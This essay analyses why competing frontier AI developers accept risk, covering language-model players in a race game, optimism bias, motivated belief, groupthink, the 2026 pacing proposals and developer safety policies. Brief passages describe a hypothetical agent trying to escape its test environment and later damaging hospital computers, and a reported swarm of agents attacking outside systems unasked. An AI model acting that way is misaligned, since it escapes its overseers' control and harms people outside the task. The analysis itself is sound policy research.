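In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the race with language models as players. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human figure of 56%, and three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

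Some models responded to the stated risk far more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind. In races with three to five players, it chose Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% of the time in the lead. Position made hardly any difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

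Adding competitors had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. GPT-5-nano did so 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's rate stayed between 84% and 87%. Pham and colleagues warn that adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the number of players.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly recalled the rules 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Instructions about a fictional executive's attitude to risk could shift a model's rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The results are therefore poor evidence of how human developers behave, but they show that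 the same payoffs can produce very different amounts of risk-taking, depending on the player and the task description.

### When developers disagree about the risk

Fernández Domingos and Han's participants could see their exact risk on the screen. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model and the developers in Gan's also know exactly how dangerous each choice is. Polborn's developers do not know the critical level, but they all agree on the odds. In Tan's model, developers may disagree about who is safer, but the model does not cover how such errors arise or how often the most optimistic developer decides.

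These studies support the premise that competition makes developers accept more risk. They do not test the compounding argument itself, which is about what happens when developers who are willing to accept more risk also make errors in estimating it.

In a real case that Polborn describes, Manhattan Project physicists had to estimate the chance that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly lower. Polborn regards that precision as fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. An early hydrogen bomb test later released two and a half times the energy its designers had calculated, because they had overlooked one ingredient's contribution.

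Polborn's model can illustrate how such errors might interact with a race, although he doesn't use it that way. With two developers and the values in the table, each accepts a catastrophe probability of 42%. Suppose one of them believes that every level of restriction is half as dangerous as it really is. It loosens its restrictions until it thinks the risk is 42%, when the true risk is 83%. The other developer knows the true risk, but tightening its own restrictions would not make anyone safer, so it matches its rival, whereas under the curse alone an accurate developer would hold back.

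Random errors can also reverse Polborn's finding about the number of developers. Suppose each developer's estimate of the danger is as likely to be too high as too low, and is typically off by a factor of about 1.6. As in the unilateralist's curse, the developer with the lowest estimate then decides for everyone, and the true risk is typically about 55% with two developers and 68% with five. Without the errors, five developers were slightly safer than two.

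An experiment could test this by giving each participant a private, imperfect estimate of the risk and making Unsafe choices dangerous to everyone. Some participants would play for the same stakes but with no prize for finishing first.

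## How competition favours low estimates of risk

In the joint model, every developer has the same optimism bias b, with no specified cause. Competition could produce this bias in two ways. The first is selection, because people who think the risk is low are more likely to found companies, attract investors and stay than people who think it is high. The second is motivated belief, a sincere but mistaken belief that a person holds partly because it serves their interests. People inside a company may come to think the risk is lower because their work, pay and standing depend on that view.

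Selection can make a whole industry more optimistic about risk without anyone changing their mind. A company could correct for this by hiring more worried people, but if its staff are also prone to motivated belief, the new hires may not stay worried for long.

### How selection shifts a group

Bostrom and colleagues briefly discuss selection when they ask who should vote on a risky act. Some people may be unable to carry it out only because they judged it a bad idea and stopped developing the ability. A vote among those able to act would exclude them.

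Suppose ten researchers consider building a system with V* = −1, and their estimates have the same random errors as before. The estimates average about −1. If the five most pessimistic researchers take up other work, the average among the remaining five rises to about −0.26, although nobody has revised an estimate.

This doesn't make it more likely that one of the original ten goes ahead, because the most optimistic researcher would have stayed anyway. Selection raises P when other optimists fill the empty places. If an industry has room for five developers and all of them come from the more optimistic half of a large pool, each has a 32% chance of going ahead instead of 16%. The chance that at least one goes ahead rises from 58% to 85%, about the same as with a bias of 0.5.

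These figures assume that people who were optimistic when they entered the field are just as optimistic about the later decision. If the correlation between their estimates at those two points is only 0.5, P is 77%.

Selection has less effect when the act is very harmful. Drawing developers from the most optimistic half of the pool can at most double each one's chance of going ahead, so for V* = −3 it raises P only from 0.7% to 1.3%. To reach the 58% that a shift of 2 produces, the industry would have to draw its developers from the most optimistic 0.9% of the pool. Selection that narrow is possible, because very few AI researchers run a frontier developer, but it would have to be based on low estimates of risk and not mainly on talent or money.

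A monopoly would also attract optimists, but if its head lost confidence and stopped, the work would stop. In a competitive field, a more optimistic rival can hire the staff and continue. Competition also does not reliably remove people who underestimate the risk of a rare disaster, since most of their launches will go well.

### Whether the overconfident enter more often

Entrepreneurs are optimistic about their own businesses. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed 2,994 entrepreneurs and found that 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or more, and a third were certain they would succeed. Only 39% gave other businesses like theirs a chance that high.

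In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested whether overconfidence draws people into contests. In each round, players decided whether to enter a market where only a set number of entrants could succeed. If that number was four, the top four entrants would share $50 and the others would lose $10 each, so a group of nine entrants would break even. Chance decided the ranking in half the rounds, and players' scores on puzzles or a quiz decided it in the other half.

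More people entered when the ranking depended on skill. The effect was strongest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. They seemed to forget that the other volunteers also considered themselves skilled. Players also forecast how many others would enter, and these forecasts suggested that underestimating the number of entrants did not fully explain their decisions.

The finding has not replicated well. Six of the eight original sessions included only men. In *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Danková and Servátka (2019) repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women and could not reproduce the main result. Volunteers who knew that skill would matter entered less often, mainly because the women among them did worse on the sports and current affairs quiz and sensibly stayed out. In a second experiment with addition problems, they found no effect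 of overconfidence or self-selection on entry.

Moore and Cain (2007) also found that people crowd into contests that seem easy and stay out of ones that seem hard. Making a frontier AI system safe is hard, which suggests that misjudging their relative skill might keep people out. These experiments bear most directly on a developer's belief that it is more careful than its rivals. Entrants could not harm people outside the contest in any of them.

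### Who leaves

Resignations are the most visible sign of selection. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, so Coxon had been building the systems rather than checking their safety. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, quotes him as saying that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

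David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years at the company. He wrote in The Atlantic that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moved from launch to launch too quickly to take enough care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices (*OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, The News International, 2026).

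Robinson's main complaint was about what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. The News International adds that he criticised an optimism that assumes problems will be sorted out. If he is right, OpenAI's culture keeps estimates of risk low among the people who stay, which is closer to motivated belief than to selection.

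Both men left because they thought their employers were taking too much risk, which is consistent with selection. But two resignations are not enough to show that pessimists leave more often than optimists, because optimists also change jobs and seldom explain why publicly. Hubinger agreed with Coxon but stayed. One departure also barely changes the average opinion at a large company. If 1,000 employees put the risk at 10% on average and one who puts it at 50% leaves, the average falls to 9.96%. A departure matters more when the person who leaves wrote the launch reports and a less worried colleague takes over.

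Public resignations can also work against the bias. When Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, his colleagues did not learn why. Coxon and Robinson made their reasons public, which gave rivals and former colleagues evidence against going ahead that they would not have got from a quiet refusal.

### How a role changes what people believe

Working at a company may lead people to think the risk is low, or people who already think so may be more likely to work there. Experimenters can separate these two effects by assigning roles at random.

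*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment in which 98 business students played the two sides of a $100,000 lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence and then predicted what a judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy. They had 30 minutes to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes that passed.

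On average, plaintiffs predicted an award $21,783 higher than defendants did, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. In the other pairs, each student first listed the weaknesses in their own case. Their gap was only $4,676, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and only 4% failed to settle. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference, because they expected it in their opponents but thought they were immune themselves.

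The point at which people learn their role also seems to matter. In a replication of an earlier version of this experiment, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) found that fewer pairs settled if participants knew their side before they read the evidence, although the effect was substantially smaller than in the original. This suggests knowing their role affects how people interpret the evidence. A developer's staff usually already know the company wants to launch when they read test results.

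*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) provides the strongest evidence, from a study of 473 experienced debaters at four international competitions. The organisers randomly assigned each debater a side 15 minutes before the debate. After preparing, debaters thought that facts helpful to their own side were more likely to be true, with a gap of about 7 percentage points between the two sides. The two sides also differed by 6 points in how often they expected each side to win in other rooms. The assigned side barely affected how debaters divided money between related charities.

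Debaters still showed most of the effect after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments. Paying them ten times as much for accurate answers did not clearly reduce it. More experienced debaters showed less of it in their factual beliefs, but not in their confidence. Hearing an opponent's objections may therefore help less than writing down the weaknesses in one's own case, which had almost closed the gap between plaintiffs and defendants.

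The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies. The 7 points measure the distance between two opposing sides, so each side moved by about 3.5 points, or 0.13 standard deviations. Setting b to 0.13 in the joint model would raise P from 58% to about 66% for five developers and an act with V* = −1, and from 0.7% to 1% for V* = −3. The comparison is rough, but fifteen minutes of preparation clearly doesn't make a careful person reckless, and no experiment has tested the effect over a whole career.

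An employee may also have to argue for the company and then judge it. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* gives the example of an auditor who tells a client that her firm can help it succeed. When she later assesses whether the client will survive, her own arguments come to mind more easily than the reasons for doubt. An AI executive is in a similar position when reading a safety report just after persuading investors that the system will be safe and profitable.

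Motivated belief also makes it harder to divide the combined shift into b and g. If people believe what it is in their interest to believe, a bigger prize raises g directly and also raises b. Removing the prize would then do more good than the joint model implies, because it would also remove a reason for optimism, though people might be slow to give up beliefs they had already formed.

### How one group's denial can spread

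These experiments deal with individuals, whereas Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, examines when a whole group will ignore bad news that all its members can see. In his model, people care about what eventually happens to them and also feel hope or dread while they wait. Someone who ignores a warning can feel hopeful for a while, but makes a worse decision as a result.

An example with five companies shows how the formulas work. Each company shares equally in the results of all five companies' actions. If they all carry on, each gains 1 if their technology is sound and loses 1 if it is unsafe. Each company that carries on with unsafe technology therefore reduces every company's payoff by 0.2. Carrying on also takes effort worth 0.1. At first the technology has a 90% chance of being sound, but public evidence then shows that it is unsafe. Hope and dread about the final result count for a quarter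 as much as the result itself.

| One company's choice | The other four face the facts | The other four ignore them |
|---|---|---|
| Face the facts and stop | 0 | −1.00 |
| Ignore them and carry on | −0.05 | −0.90 |

If the other four companies stop, a company that also stops has nothing to fear. If it ignored the evidence, it could look forward to a gain of 1, and that anticipation would be worth 0.25 to it. But carrying on would mean a loss of 0.3 in effort and harm, which is more than 0.25, so it accepts the evidence.

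If the other four carry on, a company that faces the facts knows that it will lose 0.8 whatever it does, and dread adds another 0.2 to the loss. If it ignores the evidence, it goes back to thinking the technology is probably sound and expects to gain 0.8, and that hope is worth 0.2 to it. Replacing dread with hope is now worth 0.4, more than the 0.3 the company loses by carrying on. It is therefore stable for all five to face the facts or for all five to ignore the evidence, although they are all much better off facing the facts. A single company that bore all the harm itself would lose 0.85 by ignoring the evidence, so it would have no reason to do so.

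Under what Bénabou calls the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle, denial spreads when other people's denial does harm, because the harm makes the truth more unpleasant. When other people's optimism is helpful, as in a sports team, the truth becomes easier to accept and denial tends to limit itself. The harmful case applies to rivals who might cause a shared catastrophe. Bénabou's model includes no prize for being first, so the pressure to deny risk would come on top of the competitive gain.

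The ventures that Bénabou considers most prone to collective denial resemble frontier AI development in some ways. They involve new and complex technologies that are usually profitable but carry a small chance of disaster, and participants have much to lose and few ways out. AI researchers can change jobs easily, which should make denial less likely, but a new job would not protect them from a catastrophe. Bénabou also finds that beliefs spread down a hierarchy, because a leader's mistakes hurt the staff more than the staff's mistakes hurt the leader. If selection puts an optimist at the top, motivated belief could then lead the rest of the company to share that optimism.

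Direct evidence for the model is limited, and Bénabou noted in 2013 that nobody had yet formally studied motivated belief at the level of a firm or market. He cites a study of the American housing bubble by Cheng and colleagues, which found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers or outside financial analysts to buy a house for themselves at the peak. The managers apparently believed in the market they were selling. But people who were already confident about house prices may have been more likely to take those jobs, which could also explain the difference.

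In Bénabou's model, everyone also sees the same clear warning, whereas AI developers have private and ambiguous test results. Such results are easier to explain away, but they also make honest errors more likely.

### What leaders and staff say about the risk

Several heads of leading AI developers have said the risk is substantial, which suggests that competition does not strongly favour low estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% at an Axios event in September 2025. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, put the chance of annihilation at 20% on Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in June 2025 that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", though he expected humanity to rise to the challenge.

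Some staff give high figures too. The Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter (*AISN #81*) reported that Hubinger personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control was 5%. The questions differ, and a few prominent people are not a representative sample of their companies, but these figures do not suggest that competition has left only optimists in charge.

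A different kind of selection may explain this. People who expect AI to be weak have little reason to build it or fear it. Those who found frontier companies tend to expect it to be very powerful, which makes both great success and great disaster seem more likely. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic cited the dangers of AI as a reason for starting. Selection could therefore favour people who think AI is more dangerous overall but are confident that they can manage the danger themselves.

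However, high estimates don't rule out optimism bias. If the true risk is 50%, someone who puts it at 25% is still far too optimistic. Nobody knows the true figure, so published estimates cannot measure b directly. But they do show that the leaders who gave them aren't going ahead simply because they think the danger is negligible.

### Whether stated estimates guide decisions

When chief executives give interviewers an estimate of AI risk, it covers the whole future of AI. A launch decision concerns one system, about which the same person may be far less worried. If 100 launches by all developers together carry a total risk of 25%, spread evenly, each adds only about 0.3%. Alongside his high estimate for the decade, Hubinger judged that current models pose little risk. These views are consistent, but someone who holds both could easily be too optimistic about the next launch, and small,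 convenient errors in each estimate could add up over many decisions. Companies may also disagree more about whether a particular test result is alarming than about the overall danger.

Leaders may also benefit from stating a high risk. Doing so can persuade investors that the technology is powerful and attract researchers who want to work on safety. It can also help justify rules that hold back rivals, one of the selfish reasons for wanting regulation that UChicago Harris describes. If leaders exaggerate for these reasons, their private estimates are lower than their public ones, and competition may still have favoured optimists.

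But this explanation doesn't fit every case. A company gains little when its head of alignment research says publicly that it has no plan, and public warnings give regulators and critics a reason to slow the company down. Coxon gave up his job over his view of the risk, so he at least wasn't expressing that view to help his employer.

Suppose Amodei's 25% estimate is sincere. Someone who cares only about the common good could still go ahead if the benefit of a good outcome would be more than a third of the harm of a bad one, since the good outcome is three times as likely. They could also go ahead for a smaller benefit if they thought a less careful rival would otherwise build the technology first. If neither condition holds, optimism about the overall risk cannot explain the decision, which must also depend on competitive gain.

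## How to tell honest error from incentives

A developer that takes a risky step may have misjudged the danger, or it may have judged the danger correctly and decided the gain was worth the risk. A record of launches cannot distinguish these cases, because bias and gain appear only as a sum in the joint model. Other evidence can sometimes distinguish them.

### Four explanations of a risky step

A hypothetical developer tests an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself. In one of 500 trials, the agent tries to break out of its sealed test environment. The developer releases it anyway, and it later damages the computer systems of several hospitals.

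The engineers wrongly blamed the escape attempt on a fault in the test. This could be an honest error, meaning that they sincerely misjudged the risk and the developer's interests did not cause the mistake. If so, they would have drawn the same conclusion about a system that nobody planned to sell.

Motivated belief is also sincere, but the believer's interests help produce it. The engineers found the supposed fault a week before a launch that their bonuses depended on, and they stopped looking. If the agent had belonged to a rival, they would have kept looking.

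The developer may instead have acted for competitive gain, knowing the step was harmful overall. In that case, its chief executive accepted that the escape attempt was real and expected the release to do more harm than good, but went ahead because a rival was about to win the company's largest customer.

The developer and its critics may also differ in their values. Both put the chance of serious damage at 2%. The chief executive thinks getting new cancer treatments a year earlier is worth that risk, and the critics don't. She would have released the agent even without a competitor.

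In the joint model, honest error is mostly part of the random error d, and competitive gain is g. Motivated belief is the part of the bias b that grows with the prize. A difference of values changes V*, since people who weigh benefits and harms differently value the same outcome differently.

### What four tests can show

The table gives four questions about a developer and the answer that each explanation predicts.

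| Question | Honest error | Motivated belief | Competitive gain | Difference of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it stop when shown others' evidence? | Yes | Slowly or not at all | No | No |
| Does it act differently when only the prize or a rival's distance changes? | No | Yes | Yes | Usually no |
| Would it accept a common rule that it won't adopt alone? | No | No | Yes | Usually no |
| Do its errors lean towards "safe"? | No | Yes | No | No |

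**Evidence from others** is most likely to change a developer's decision when the developer has made an honest mistake. Suppose a developer estimates the value of a release at +0.5, and four equally reliable, independent estimates average −1.2. The average of all five is −0.86, so a developer that has made an honest mistake should stop. A developer that would also gain a competitive advantage worth 1 from the release will still go ahead. A developer that wants to believe the release is safe, and gives each outside estimate a tenth of the weight of its own, will also go ahead because its weighted average is just above zero.

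This test cannot separate competitive gain from a difference of values, because in both cases the developer already accepts the facts. It can also make an honest developer look driven by incentives, since rivals have a reason to exaggerate dangers and a sensible developer will discount some of their warnings. A more revealing test is whether the developer questions reassuring evidence as hard as alarming evidence of the same quality.

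A change in what a developer stands to gain should not affect its decisions if it is honestly mistaken about the risk. If a company cuts its testing from eight weeks to two because a rival has announced a launch date, its engineers have learned nothing new about their system. Either competitive gain or motivated belief could explain the cut. Internal documents might show which, because the company's private risk estimate would fall under motivated belief but stay the same if the company were knowingly accepting more risk for competitive gain.

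If competition makes no difference to the decision, the cause could be honest error or a difference of values. But hurrying when a rival gets close doesn't prove a motive of private gain, because someone who cares which company or country wins will also hurry if they oppose that rival. A rival's actual launch is a poor time for this test because it is also weak evidence that such systems are safe, which could change an honest developer's judgment.

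A rule that binds all developers removes the competitive disadvantage of slowing down, so a developer that would slow down if not for that disadvantage should accept it. A developer that believes its system is safe, whether honestly or for convenience, will see the rule as a pointless delay. One that wants the benefits sooner will see it as harmful. We therefore can't tell from a refusal whether the developer is honestly mistaken, believes what suits it or has different values.

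Accepting the rule is also ambiguous evidence. A developer with no private gain might refuse to stop alone only because it thinks a rival would do the same harm anyway, and a market leader might want a rule that keeps its competitors behind it.

**The direction of errors** is hard to measure because outsiders mostly see launches. Suppose good and bad acts are equally common, their values vary as much as the errors do, and an unbiased developer launches whenever its estimate is positive. It will overestimate the acts it launches by 0.56 standard deviations on average and underestimate the ones it declines by the same amount. Anyone who looked only at its launches would think it was biased, so a fair check must include the acts it declined.

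The check also needs many forecasts with known outcomes. A standard significance test would need about 32 to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.5, and about 460 for the bias of 0.13 found in experienced debaters. Even a clear bias across the industry would not prove motivated belief, because competition may have selected people whose optimism was honest. Without a bias, the cause could still be honest error, competitive gain or a difference of values.

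### The calls for a joint slowdown in 2026

In 2026 the heads of the leading developers asked for limits they had not fully adopted, so the common-rule test applies to them. By mid-July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had each published a plan for regulating AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted independent testing and an American-led body, but disagreed about Washington's role.

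On July 28, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (text reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

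That is the competitive-gain explanation, given by the companies' own employees. But the signatories asked for an option to use later, and did not say that their employers were already going too fast. OpenAI's statement of support, which Mowshowitz also quotes, is similarly conditional and places the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) calls for a slowdown now. He writes that he was convinced because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The attack involved a rival's system, so his response to it is some sign that others' evidence can change his mind.

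His plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only one of them on its own, giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Limits on the speed of progress would require coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then between governments. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

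Dario Amodei's rivals agreed with him within hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and Demis Hassabis thought the direction was correct, though the details needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

A better case for the test came at the end of November, when Amodei proposed a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including a speed limit on AI that builds better AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already runs a 14-day version.

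A developer that thought a new model was safe to use immediately would have no reason to propose waiting either 14 or 60 days. One that considers at least 60 days prudent but waits only 14 seems to be accepting more risk than it would under a rule that applied to all developers. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps, so the gap between the two waits may narrow.

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a memo on the same day as Part 2. VandeHei and Allen report that Altman and Brockman want shared limits on how far AI can surpass human intelligence, and want laboratories to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

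Honest error cannot fully explain the pace of the race, because these leaders say the pace is dangerous but largely keep to it. It could still explain particular releases, since someone who thinks the industry is moving too fast can be sincerely wrong about one system.

It is harder to tell from the statements which of the other explanations applies. In Part 2 Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping altogether: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it is possible to build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it wasn't possible. The first reason concerns rivals, the second is a value judgment, and the third is an estimate of risk. Any of them might be enough for him, and new evidence about the danger would test only the third.

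In the September essay, quoted by Berkowitz, Amodei also writes that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. So if the lead shrank, he would accept less delay even if the evidence about the danger stayed the same. The pursuit of competitive gain would produce this behaviour, but so would a sincere belief that a Chinese victory would be worse for the world.

### Whether the offers are cheap

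A company risks little by offering to obey a rule that is unlikely to pass. Suppose a rule would cost a company 100 units, and the company's endorsement raises the chance that it passes from 2% to 3%. The endorsement costs the company 1 unit in expectation, and goodwill from the public or job applicants could easily be worth more.

In mid-September a rule looked unlikely. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026) reported that President Trump and Congress were not rushing to act. By the time Part 2 appeared, the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and Parekh expected the proposals to shape the rules written in 2027. An endorsement in November was therefore more likely to have a downside for whoever made it, which makes it slightly better evidence of sincerity. But a law would still need the president's signature, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry,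 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic.

Sacrifices that a company makes without a law requiring them are better evidence. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic kept preparing its own share sale, and Karpf (2026) comments in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was not worried enough to delay it. Neither decision directly shows how fast a company is developing AI, though, because a company can race or slow down whether or not it sells shares to the public.

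Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), agrees that the company sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it does not. The joint model would predict this mixed record for a developer with a moderate competitive gain, which it would forgo only when the harm looked large enough.

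### Whether the offers protect incumbents

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, suspects that the companies want rules for their own benefit. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports his reply that the easiest way for them to avoid building superintelligence was to agree among themselves not to. He objected to suspending antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel", and to replacing product liability with an approval process. He wrote that if they did not slow down voluntarily, it would show that they had been seeking regulatory capture, or control over the rules meant to restrain them.

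The suspicion extends beyond Trump's supporters. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei asked for a slowdown while his company was winning. A speed limit could preserve that lead, and audits and resident evaluators would burden a start-up more than a company with billions in revenue.

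Sacks's dare is a poor test of motives, however. A developer seeking regulatory capture would ask for a law instead of slowing down alone, but so would one that sincerely feared the technology and expected its rivals to overtake it. His stronger point is that the leading companies could agree to slow down. But Amodei had already written in the September essay that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. If so, the companies' failure to agree shows little about their motives until a government has told them which kinds of coordination it allows.

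Sacks also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Someone who thinks the danger is small tends to look for another motive behind the warnings, so Sacks's reading of them depends partly on his own estimate of the risk.

The details of the proposals weaken part of his charge. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes from Part 2, Amodei writes that complying with a new law should not protect companies from liability, and that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas. A company seeking a shield from lawsuits would want the opposite. It is also hard to explain OpenAI's support as a wish to protect Anthropic's lead, since Karpf considers OpenAI to be behind Anthropic. But the companies involved are all large and could share an interest in keeping newcomers out.

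A more demanding test would offer the leading developer a rule that would end its lead, such as making only the most advanced developer wait until others catch up. A company that mainly wanted to protect its position would reject this rule, while one that feared the technology might accept it. But the fearful company could also honestly object that the rule would put a less careful rival in front.

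### Whether racing is itself a sign of error

News reports often describe the developers' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios did in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If that is right, a developer can race without making a mistake. But if the danger is great enough, racing may be against a developer's own interest, in which case a developer that races must have misunderstood its situation. Barnett's view that the race is "epistemic, not game-theoretic" is a version of this argument.

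In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the dilemma with simple payoffs, but they reject this picture because it leaves out most of the danger. If neither side races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Under these payoffs, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.

To add the danger, let h be the expected harm that falls on each side when anybody races. For instance, a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost a side 20 units makes h equal to 2. One side's payoffs are then:

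| One side's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 − h |
| Race | 4 − h | 2 − h |

When h is below 1, racing is still better whatever the rival does. When h is above 1, a side does better by holding back if its rival does, so mutual restraint is stable. But if the rival races, racing is still better by 2 units, however large h is, because the harm happens either way. Game theorists call this second case a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they doubt the others.

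If both sides race because each correctly expects the other to, neither holds a false belief, however large the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible. In 2025 they did not think a race to artificial general intelligence had begun.

The result changes if each racer adds its own danger. If both sides race, each gets 2 − 2h, while a side that holds back as the other races gets −h. When h is above 2, each side should hold back even if the other races, so a side that still races has either misjudged the danger or valued the prize more highly than the table assumes.

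The whole argument depends on h, which counts only the harm that falls on the racer. Suppose racing is expected to do 100 units of harm to the world, and the developer bears 0.5% of it. Its h is then 0.5, so it gains by racing regardless of what its rival does, although the world loses far more than the developer gains. This developer could fully understand the danger and still race.

A company's shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however much damage the company does to others, so a small h is plausible for many disasters. Extinction is harder to pass on to other people, because the company's chief executive would die too. But the executive has only one life to lose. If racing adds 1 percentage point to the chance of extinction, the executive might accept that risk for wealth, fame or the hope of medical cures, as climbers accept a similar risk on Everest. The other eight billion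 people would face the same added risk, and most of them would get far less in return.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine when pausing would be in two rival states' interest. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. If losing control of the technology would be harmful enough, both states pause. If it would be less harmful, each may be willing to pause but not trust the other to do so. If it would be less harmful still and the states are nearly level, the only stable outcome is a race. In other cases, the leader pauses and the state behind gambles on overtaking it.

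Roussel and colleagues think that the conditions for a stable pause are limited now, but they expect them to improve as people come to see the danger as greater. On their view, a state that races today need not be making a mistake. Racing is the strongest evidence of error when a developer is far ahead of its rivals and would suffer much of the harm itself, since it could slow down and lose little. If such a developer still hurried, competitive gain would be a poor explanation, and the remaining ones would be honest error, motivated belief or a difference of values.

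## What frontier developers did in 2025 and 2026

Frontier developers publish safety policies that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model with those capabilities must have. A company can also use its policy to state, before any particular launch, how much a rival's behaviour would change its own. Its later decisions are harder to interpret because outsiders rarely see the risk estimates behind them.

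### What the policies say about rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires of its own models in an area where another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI reasons that a rival's careless release raises the risk everyone already faces, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve.

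This is the "someone else will do it anyway" argument with conditions. Under the condition about overall risk, OpenAI can lower its safeguards only when k, the share of the harm that a second launch still adds, is close to zero. If each system added its own danger, OpenAI would not meet that condition.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. If every developer adopted the same clause, each would need to be only slightly more careful than the least careful one. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

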